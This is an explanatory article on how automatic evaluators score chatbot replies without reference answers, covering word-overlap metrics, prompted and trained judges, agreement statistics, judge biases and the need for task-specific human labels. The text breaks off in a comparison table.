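# Judging chatbot replies without reference answers, and the shortage of labels for training evaluators

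## How does an evaluator score a chatbot's reply without a reference answer?

An evaluator is a model that scores a chatbot's replies. Developers use evaluators to compare versions of a chatbot before release and to monitor its quality afterwards, since nobody can read every conversation. Some evaluators are large language models (LLMs) that follow written instructions; the chatbot itself is usually an LLM too. Developers train other evaluators on replies that people have already graded. Both kinds can work without a reference answer, which is an example of a good reply that someone wrote or approved in advance. Automatic scoring originally relied on reference answers, but they are poorly suited to judging conversation.

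### Word overlap

A customer writes to a shop: "The kettle I ordered arrived broken. Can I get my money back?" The shop's support team has approved this reference answer: "Yes. Send us a photo of the damage and we will refund you within seven days." The chatbot replies: "Sorry about that! Upload a picture under My Orders. Your money comes back inside one week." Either answer would do, though the only word they share is "a".

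BLEU, a measure that dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation, counts shared runs of words. For runs of length *n*, it takes the fraction of the reply's runs that also occur in the reference, $P_n$, and then combines the fractions:

$$\text{BLEU-}N = b \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} \beta_n \log P_n\right)$$

The weights $\beta_n$ are usually equal, $b$ is a penalty for replies shorter than the reference, and $N$ is most often 4. In the kettle example $P_1$ is 1/16 and $P_2$ is zero, so BLEU is zero for any $N$ above 1. ROUGE-L, which comes from text summarization, is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. It balances the share of the reply that the series covers against the share of the reference. Here the series is one word long and the score is 0.06. If the chatbot had promised a refund "within seven years" and otherwise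 copied the reference, BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L would both be about 0.94, and neither measure uses what the customer asked.

Translation suffers less from this, because a sentence has fewer reasonable translations than a conversation has reasonable replies. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) measured the problem in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*. They asked 25 volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5, using 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical support forum for the Ubuntu operating system, with five candidate replies to each. They then compared the ratings with each automatic measure using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. On Twitter, BLEU-4 reached 0.34 and ROUGE 0.12. On Ubuntu, no measure had a correlation distinguishable from zero. A hundred replies per source is a small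 sample, but the ratings from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95, so people clearly saw differences between the replies. Measures that compared word meanings instead of the words themselves, using vectors that place related words close together, did no better, reaching at most 0.23 on Twitter.

More reference answers per question would help in principle. The same researchers doubted that anyone could collect enough of them.

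### Scoring from instructions

A reference-free evaluator scores a reply using only the conversation and the criteria. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong et al., 2024) describes every LLM evaluation as a single function. The function takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item to score and an optional reference, which reference-free evaluation omits. It returns a result, an explanation and feedback for improving the text.

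A prompted judge is a general LLM used as an evaluator without training for the task. The developer puts the conversation, the reply, a rubric and an output format into one prompt. A rubric is a list of written criteria with a description of what earns each score. In the kettle example, a reply might pass only if it confirms the refund, tells the customer what to do next, and promises the money within seven days. This rubric contains the shop's policy but no reference answer, so a reply in any wording can pass, and the "seven years" reply should fail. The LLM writes its verdict in the requested format, usually after some reasoning, and an ordinary program extracts the verdict from the text.

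Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published typical prompts in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Under the prompt for scoring a single reply, the judge considers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, writes a short explanation, and then gives a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets. For longer conversations, they found it best to show the whole exchange in one prompt, because the judge had trouble locating the chatbot's earlier answer when they split the turns across two prompts.

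Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, added two refinements. Their developer-written prompt describes the task and one criterion, such as how engaging a reply is on a scale from 1 (dull) to 3 (interesting). The LLM first writes its own list of evaluation steps from that description, and those steps become part of the prompt. It then fills in a form with a number. The final score, however, is an average of all the possible numbers, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each:

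$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

G-Eval asks an LLM to rate a reply, then averages the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the LLM assigns to it. If the probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the score is 2.5. Averaging helps separate replies that would otherwise tie, because LLMs tend to answer in whole numbers and often repeat one of them, such as 3 on a five-point scale. GPT-4 did not expose its probabilities at the time, so G-Eval ran each prompt 20 times and used the frequency of each rating instead. On Topical-Chat, a collection of dialogue replies that people had rated for four qualities, G-Eval with GPT-4 had an average Spearman correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings, compared with 0.26 for BLEU-4 and 0.24 for ROUGE-L.

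### Scoring from examples

A trained evaluator learns its standard from labels. A label is a verdict on one reply or a pair of replies: a pass or fail, a score, or a preference. Training adjusts the evaluator's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its verdicts come close to the ones people gave.

ADEM, an early example for chatbots, is simple enough to follow all the way through. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, paid crowd workers to score 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations, one score per reply. A neural network that had already learned to predict the next turn of a conversation converted each text into a vector, which the researchers then compressed to 50 numbers. ADEM computes its score from three such vectors, **c** for the conversation, **r** for a reference answer and **r̂** for the chatbot's reply:

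$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf{c} \cdot M\hat{\mathbf{r}} + \mathbf{r} \cdot N\hat{\mathbf{r}} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. *M* and *N* are grids of numbers, the only part that training fits to the human scores. The constants α and β bring the result into the range 1 to 5. The first term is large when the reply's vector, after *M* transforms it, points in the same direction as the conversation's vector. The second term compares the reply with the reference in the same way, using *N*.

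ADEM therefore used a reference answer, but Lowe and colleagues also trained C-ADEM, a version that drops the second term and needs no reference. On 616 test replies, C-ADEM reached a Spearman correlation of 0.37 with the human scores, against 0.43 for the full model and 0.06 for BLEU-4. Most of the full model's correlation thus remained without the reference answer. Neither figure is high, but some of the shortfall probably comes from noise in the labels, since each reply had only one human score.

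Newer trained evaluators use a much larger language model in place of ADEM's small network. Some still output a number. A reward model, which developers also use to train chatbots, scores each reply separately, and *JudgeBench* (2024), a test for evaluators, counts the reply with the higher score as the preferred one. Others are LLMs that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of judging so that they write a verdict. *FairJudge* (2026) lists PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus among them. Like a prompted judge, a fine-tuned judge takes in text and returns a verdict, and Prometheus even takes a rubric as part of its input. But the standard a fine-tuned judge applies depends heavily on its training examples, which a developer cannot change by editing a prompt.

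### One reply or two

Either form of evaluator can score pointwise, one reply at a time, or pairwise, choosing the better of two. A few systems rank a whole list. Pairwise scoring picks up small differences that a ten-point scale misses. But the number of comparisons grows quickly, as Zheng and colleagues note, because it rises with the square of the number of chatbots. Ten chatbots make 45 pairs per question, and twenty make 190. Pointwise scoring avoids this, but its scores may shift when the developer changes the judge model.

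Whether to compare replies or score them directly also depends on the criterion. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a practitioner's guide, recommends comparing pairs for subjective qualities such as tone and persuasiveness, and direct scoring for questions like whether a reply breaks a policy. The "seven years" reply is wrong regardless of what it is compared with. A deployed chatbot also normally produces one reply per question, so there is no second reply to compare.

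Picking the reply with the higher score turns pointwise scores into a pairwise choice. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested this with judges that scored replies from 1 to 5 without a reference. The resulting choices matched human preferences 80.0% of the time on average for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and 67.8% for eleven open models, compared with about 50% for guessing.

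Scoring replies separately and comparing them in pairs can give contradictory results. Li and colleagues point out that an LLM may give reply A a 5 and reply B a 4, then choose B when it sees them side by side. It may also choose A over B and B over C, but not A over C. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored pairs of replies on a ten-point scale. The average gap was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, with no significant difference between the two sets of replies. The same models still picked winners in pairwise mode, and on many of the questions with almost no gap in score, the winner changed from run to run. A single pairwise win is therefore weak evidence that one reply is better, so it helps to repeat the comparison and allow ties.

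### People's verdicts as the yardstick

Without a reference answer, nothing in the task itself shows whether an evaluator's score is right, so the score can only be checked against human opinion. Lowe and colleagues built ADEM on the explicit assumption that a good chatbot is one whose replies people rate as appropriate. Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard for preferences, but complain that it is slow and costly. The 2016 study by Liu and colleagues concluded that researchers should avoid using a measure on a new task until someone has compared it with human judgement on that task, a rule that still holds.

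*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes the two usual ways to compare an evaluator's scores with people's judgments. For pairs of replies, researchers check whether the evaluator gives the higher score to the reply that people preferred. For single ratings, they compute the correlation between the evaluator's scores and people's. Some of the standard test sets use GPT-4's judgments instead of people's, so a good result on those mostly shows that the evaluator agrees with GPT-4.

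For pass-or-fail verdicts the obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of replies on which the evaluator and the person reach the same verdict. It can flatter an evaluator badly when most replies are good. Suppose a person and a judge each grade the same 100 replies:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 66 | 14 | 80 |
| Person fails | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

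They agree on 72 replies, so raw agreement is 0.72. But a judge that handed out its 80 passes at random would be expected to match the person on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judge has actually used:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.72 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.125$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the share of replies on which random verdicts would match the person's. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means worse than chance. The low kappa is fair because this judge caught only 6 of the 20 bad replies. A judge that passed every reply would have higher raw agreement, 0.80 instead of 0.72, but a kappa of 0. Real evaluations also have a gap between raw agreement and kappa, though a smaller one. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review,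 cites one dataset with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

Researchers disagree about using kappa when one verdict dominates. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which covers chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis, uses kappa because its researchers expected lopsided verdicts. Its three judges' kappas against the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall and from 0.34 to 1.00 on single criteria. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out because lopsided verdicts can make kappa very low even when raw agreement is high. For example, if two raters both pass the same 98 replies out of 100 and each fails a different one of the remaining two, they agree 98% of the time, but kappa is −0.01.

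That number looks absurd, but it is somewhat informative, because the sample has no case in which the judge correctly spotted a bad reply. It is probably best to report raw agreement beside the corrected figures, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does. Stating how many bad replies the sample contained is also worthwhile.

In practice, the agreement between human raters sets the ceiling for a judge's kappa. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judge's kappa with those of the ten possible pairs of its five human experts. The volunteers who rated Twitter and Ubuntu replies in 2016 had a median kappa of about 0.55 with one another, so a judge with a kappa of 0.55 on that task would agree with them about as well as another volunteer would. For more than two raters, or for scores on a scale,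 researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and can treat a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5.

### From trained measures to prompted judges

BLEU and similar measures stayed popular long after studies had shown their faults, because there was no practical alternative. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) counts only about ten automatic measures in use between 2002 and 2014, and at least 36 new ones from 2015 on. Two of the new measures appeared in 2017: ADEM, which learned from human scores, and RUBER, which tried to learn without them. Learned measures had their own weaknesses. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that simply reversing the order of the words could confuse ADEM. In 2023, G-Eval and MT-Bench made the case for prompted judges. On MT-Bench,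 a set of 80 two-turn questions built by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time when ties were excluded. A prompted judge can score replies without first being given graded examples, but checking its accuracy still requires human judgments. G-Eval used existing human ratings for this, and MT-Bench used about 3,000 expert votes.

A new task has no labels, or almost none, for training or checking an evaluator. This stage is called the cold start. When the kettle shop opens its chat service in Portuguese, starts selling insurance or rewrites its refund policy, nobody has yet graded a reply under the new conditions, so the shop has no labels to train an evaluator on. It can use a prompted judge from the first day, but it can't fill in the table of 100 replies that would show how far to trust the judge's verdicts.

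## What does automatic judging gain, and what is lost without a reference?

A prompted judge is much cheaper than a human reviewer. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) puts the cost of a verdict, which takes two model calls, at about $0.001 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A person who spends two minutes on each reply and earns $20 an hour costs about $0.67 per verdict. At these rates, grading 10,000 replies would cost between $10 and $150 with a prompted judge, compared with about $6,700 and 333 working hours with people.

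### Testing every change and every conversation

Speed matters most to developers who change their chatbot often. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how Dropbox tests Dash, an assistant that answers questions about a company's documents. Each proposed change to the code triggers about 150 standard queries, and the scores come back in under ten minutes. A person spending two minutes on each answer would need five hours. If the scores fall below a threshold, for instance because too many answers lack a citation, the change can't go ahead. A surprising number of the faults came from edits to prompts, and changing one word could ruin the citations.

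Some of these tests include a reference answer, but live conversations have none because nobody has written answers to customers' questions in advance. Dropbox still scores a continuous sample of live traffic, in the background so that users don't wait, and alerts its engineers when quality drops.

At a tenth of a cent per verdict, a smaller service could score every reply, which helps it find rare faults. Suppose one reply in 1,000 promises a refund that the kettle shop doesn't owe. A reviewer who reads 200 replies has an 82% chance of seeing none of these, while a judge that scores 10,000 will encounter about ten. But a judge that wrongly fails 2% of good replies would also flag about 200 of those, so the value of scoring every reply depends on the judge's accuracy. Dropbox still has engineers check 5–10% of the test set by hand for each release. Every few weeks they also label a sample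 of outputs and compare their labels with the judge's scores.

### Prompted judges and small trained evaluators

Model providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists what 21 general models cost as judges in April 2026. Input prices ranged from $0.15 per million tokens for GPT-4o-mini to $5.00 for Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen 3 8B, an open model small enough for most companies to fine-tune, cost $0.20. A trained evaluator of that size would therefore cost about 1/25 as much per input token as Claude Opus 4.6, but slightly more than GPT-4o-mini.

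A trained evaluator can also save money and time. Its prompt can be shorter because training has already taught it part of the judging standard. A reward model is faster too, because it doesn't write out its reasoning token by token.

The prompted judge is more flexible than a trained one. If the kettle shop extends its refund window from seven days to fourteen, someone can edit a line of the prompted judge's rubric. A trained judge may keep failing replies that are now correct, until the shop retrains it. Soumik mentions that trained judges may also fail to generalize to subjects missing from their training data.

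However, editing a rubric doesn't guarantee that the judge will follow it. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) used a prompted judge to find communication skills in job advertisements. The prompt specified that a mention of mentoring didn't count without further evidence, but the judge sometimes counted it anyway.

### Agreement with people since 2023

On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. Both figures exclude ties and any pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two replies swapped places, so the 85% is based on 859 of 1,343 votes. With both included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 66% of votes, and the experts agreed with one another on 63%.

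People have trouble with ties too. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie while the other clearly preferred one answer. When two people both picked a side, their kappa averaged 0.68. Human agreement also varies widely by task. Nine people scored 300 replies for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), and their scores had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another, so noisy labels can explain few of a judge's errors there.

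MT-Bench also showed that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% when two chatbots were about equally good to nearly 100% when one was much better. This is a drawback for a developer comparing this week's version of a chatbot with last week's, since the two are usually close in quality.

Norman and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points below its raw agreement. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511.

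The researchers attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance explains only part of it. If a third of verdicts match by luck, raw agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of 0.77, not 0.511. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie and the kappa seems to include them. With ties counted, a kappa of 0.511 would correspond to raw agreement of about 0.67, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in 2023. Better models have apparently raised agreement on MT-Bench very little, perhaps because the experts agreed with each other so seldom.

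On JudgeBench, where each pair contains one correct and one incorrect reply, the kappas of the same 21 judges varied more widely, from 0.27 to 0.88. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 were almost level on MT-Bench, at 0.451 and 0.457, but scored 0.309 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 5th place on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. (The paper's summary gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its published kappas put it at 15.) Some of these changes in rank mean little, because the MT-Bench kappas all lie between 0.376 and 0.511 and a tiny difference can move a judge several places. But MT-Bench also tests whether judges agree with people's preferences, while JudgeBench tests whether they pick the correct reply. A high rank on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge will suit a new product.

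Narrow questions seem to help automatic judges. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol checked replies against one written criterion at a time. It matched the majority of three human annotators on 89.3% of the judgments, about as often as the annotators matched one another (89.8%).

### The same wrong verdict every time

Repeating a test shows whether a judge is stable, but not whether it is right. If the kettle shop leaves the seven-day limit out of its rubric, the judge may pass the "seven years" reply on every run.

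Position bias, a tendency to favor the reply in one place, has the same effect. A judge that always chose the first reply would be perfectly repeatable, but it would be right only half the time if the better reply came first in half the pairs. Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing each pair in both orders and calculating how far the first reply's share of wins was from 50%. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, yet its position bias was 0.192, so one position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, with a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

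Most newer judges are less affected by the order of the answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, and an early version of Claude did so in 24%. In the 2026 test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a position bias of 0.002. But order can still matter on hard questions. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict after a swap on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of pairs from the harder JudgeBench.

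### Length, formatting and family

Judges can also favor long replies. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

The 2026 results on length bias conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. Soumik built 50 pairs in which the longer reply added words but no new facts, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter reply from the share for the longer one. The result was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In Norman and colleagues' study, Llama's correlation was only 0.001. Soumik's test is smaller but more direct, because it holds the content roughly constant, while in ordinary pairs length and quality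 vary together.

Formatting had an even larger effect. When two replies had the same content, four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred the one with headings, bullet points and bold type. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted reply 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers. A chatbot could therefore score higher just by adding formatting.

Own-family bias is a judge's preference for replies from itself or a related model. Zheng and colleagues saw hints of it but had too little data to be sure. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) later found that judges were more likely to pass a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. Google recommends having at least two different models score the same output, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). It also recommends a separate evaluator for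 each criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy.

Soumik compared a plain prompt with no correction to eight other ways of running a judge, including swapping the order of the replies, adding a rubric, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and combining all three. With a swap, the judge runs twice, and the result is a tie if the verdicts differ. The table shows how often the verdicts matched the benchmark's labels. LLMBar is a set of trick questions in which one reply is clearly better and the other only looks good.

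| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, swap only | LLMBar, reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |

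The combination helped three judges on MT-Bench and made almost no difference to the other two. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combination had the highest agreement of any set-up, at a fifteenth of the price of Claude. Swapping lowered every judge's agreement on LLMBar because it turned some correct verdicts into ties, which are never the right answer there. Reasoning was the safest choice, since it lowered no judge's agreement on either benchmark. It also reduced the preference for formatting, but no method reduced the preference for length in all the judges. The experiments ran in spring 2025, so a developer with a newer judge would need to repeat them.

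### Questions the judge cannot answer

These corrections don't help a judge that lacks the knowledge to grade a reply. Krumdick and colleagues tested this with 160 finance questions, which they wrote with experts, and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered the questions, and three analysts marked each of the 1,200 replies as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges. For each judge, the researchers separated the questions it answered correctly from those it got wrong. The table gives each judge's kappa with the human verdicts when it graded one reply at a time.

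| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: own answer as reference | Answered wrongly: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
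| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, no judge did much better than chance on questions it had answered incorrectly. A human-written reference raised kappa to at least 0.56. Using the judge's own answer as the reference helped little, presumably because that answer was wrong. An overall average can hide this problem, because a strong model answers most questions correctly. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more when given human-written references than GPT-4o did when given model-written ones.

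References need checking, however. GPT-4 wrote the ones supplied with MT-Bench, and 15 of the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues examined were wrong or inconsistent. A slightly wrong reference could be worse than none, because it led judges to mark correct replies as wrong. But references written by GPT-4o and confirmed by people worked almost as well as human ones. People can therefore check answers instead of writing them, which saves considerable time, since each finance question took about an hour to create.

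One checked reference may be enough. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, eleven open judges averaged 81.4% accuracy with a single reference and 82.3% with a majority vote over five.

The judges in the finance test are all old now, and stronger models can answer more of its questions, but they probably have the same difficulty with harder ones. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) had judges grade numerical answers about perovskite solar cells. With the answer key, the open model Qwen3-14B reached a kappa of 0.67. Without the key, giving it passages from the scientific literature more than doubled its kappa, but only to 0.23. Even one of the most capable models available reached only 0.58 with the passages, and it rejected a third of the correct answers.

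### What the conversation does not contain

A judge can assess some qualities from the conversation alone, such as whether a reply is polite, addresses the question and agrees with what the chatbot said earlier. A reference may even do harm here, because it is only one of many good replies. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found such harm in a test on errors in news summaries. A judge that saw only a human-written reference summary did no better than one that saw neither the reference nor the article, and it marked correct sentences as wrong. The article was more useful than the reference, though the reference did help on questions with a single correct answer.

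Other qualities depend on facts outside the conversation. If the chatbot tells the kettle customer "We sent your refund on Tuesday", the judge can grade the tone but cannot work out whether the payment went out. A more capable model couldn't either, because that information is in the shop's payment records.

A developer can often supply such facts without writing a reference answer. For live conversations, Dropbox records the documents that Dash retrieved and gives them to the judge along with the answer. The judge can then check whether the documents support each claim, but not whether the documents are up to date.

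A judge can use web search in place of reference answers when checking public facts. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 graded its own answers to a set of factual questions. Its grades implied an accuracy of 0.81 without search and 0.64 with search, almost the same as the 0.63 found by comparing the answers with references.

Developers can also have an LLM write reference answers from the chatbot's own documents, at least for test questions. In *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering*, Dang, Le and Nguyen (2026) generated 300 questions and answers from 50 Vietnamese news articles. Six judges compared a chatbot's replies with the generated answers. The best combination of judge and prompt averaged 88% accuracy across correct replies, incorrect replies and refusals. But the people who provided the true labels for measuring accuracy also compared each reply with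 the generated answer, so a mistake in that answer could have misled both them and the judge.

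## Why does a trained evaluator need human labels for each new task?

Two companies can want opposite verdicts on the same reply, so an evaluator trained on one company's labels may be wrong for the other. Suppose a customer asks, "Should I pay off my credit card or put the money into savings?" The chatbot answers, "I'm sorry, but I can't give financial advice. A qualified adviser can help you with that." A bank might pass this reply because it doesn't want a chatbot advising customers about money, but a budgeting coach who sells such advice would fail it.

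### What a label does in training

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design of a reward model. A language model converts the conversation and the reply into a vector, and a final layer multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. Training compares this output with the label using a loss, a formula whose value grows as the output moves away from the label, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

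For pass-or-fail labels the standard loss is cross-entropy:

$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right], \qquad p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $z$ is the weighted sum. The function $\sigma$ turns it into $p$, the evaluator's probability that the reply passes. The label $y$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

A toy evaluator with only two features shows what happens. The first feature, $x_1$, is 1 if the reply is polite, and the second, $x_2$, is 1 if the reply declines to answer. The weights start at 0.5 for politeness and 0 for declining. The reply about the credit card has both features, so $z$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 0.62. One training step adds $\eta(y-p)x_i$ to the weight of feature $i$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Real training uses tiny steps, but with $\eta$ set to 1 the arithmetic is easy to follow:

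| | Weight for politeness | Weight for declining | Probability of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| After the bank's label (pass) | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| After the coach's label (fail) | −0.12 | −0.62 | 0.32 |

The reply and the starting weights are the same in both cases, and only $y$ differs. The coach's label also makes the evaluator count politeness against a reply, because a single fail doesn't show which feature caused it. If the coach then passes a polite reply that answers the question, the weight for politeness rises to 0.41 and the weight for declining stays at −0.62. A real evaluator has to learn weights for thousands of features this way, which is one reason it needs many labels.

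When the labels are scores, the usual loss is the squared error, $L = (s-y)^2$, where $s$ is the evaluator's score and $y$ is the person's. If a person scored a reply 5, predicting 3 gives a loss of 4, while predicting 4 gives a loss of 1. Cross-entropy also works for a rubric with several levels, but it ignores their order, so it penalizes a near miss as much as a large error. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) therefore adds a second term that grows with the distance from the correct level.

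Preferences call for the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

The evaluator gives a score $r_c$ to the reply the person chose and $r_r$ to the rejected reply. If the scores are 1.0 and 0.5, the gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% probability that a person would make this choice, and the loss is 0.47. Training reduces the loss by widening the gap.

Scores and preferences carry slightly different information. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same pairs of replies, and in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, people still consistently preferred one reply. But the choice of training loss made little difference to the evaluator's accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models. Training on helpfulness scores gave 93.0%, while Bradley-Terry training on preferences gave 91.5%, or 92.7% when each pair was weighted by the strength of the preference. Training on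 scores first and weighted preferences afterwards gave 93.7%. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) again used weighted Bradley-Terry training for its reward models.

### What the labels decide

An evaluator learns from its labels which features of a reply matter. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three collections of human feedback and found that most personality traits counted about as much in one collection as in another. But people's choices favored politeness in two of the collections and apparently not in the third, which came from public chatbot comparisons. An evaluator trained on the third would probably not learn to reward politeness.

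Labels also show the evaluator how good a reply must be to pass. Suppose the coach's chatbot says, "Many people clear expensive debt first, but it depends on your situation." One reviewer might accept this as guidance, while another might want a firm recommendation, even though both agree that the reply should be judged on guidance. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) examined unreliable labels in a human feedback dataset and listed differing criteria and differing thresholds as separate causes.

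Preference labels can't set a pass mark. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. A developer who wants a reward model to give pass/fail verdicts also needs some labels on single replies.

The right balance between criteria also depends on the task. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer service chatbot that should be brief and a research assistant that should be thorough. A reward model trained on one fixed set of preferences learns one such balance without anyone writing it down. People also disagree on a default balance between caution and helpfulness. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators often disagreed about refusals.

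A million unlabelled conversations would show how often chatbots decline to give financial advice, but not whether the coach's chatbot should. *When Rubrics Change* (2026), which is about scoring essays, treats each rubric as a separate function from text to score. The same essay can then have several correct scores, and a model can't determine from the text alone which function to learn.

A written policy conveys part of the standard if the evaluator can apply it, but someone at the company still has to write it. *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges did worse with criteria they had generated themselves than with human-written ones, and extra computation didn't close the gap. Ready-made safety filters don't solve the problem either, since they follow principles chosen by the model's provider. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) points out that the organizations deploying these filters have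 no control over those principles.

### Evaluators trained on one task

If labels from other tasks were enough, the coach could download an evaluator that had already been trained. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by running four fine-tuned judges, JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, on one another's test sets. In the first three test sets, the judge picks the better of two replies, and the table gives the percentage of matching verdicts. In the Prometheus test set, the judge scores a single reply, and the table gives the correlation with the correct scores.

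| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 (prompted) | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

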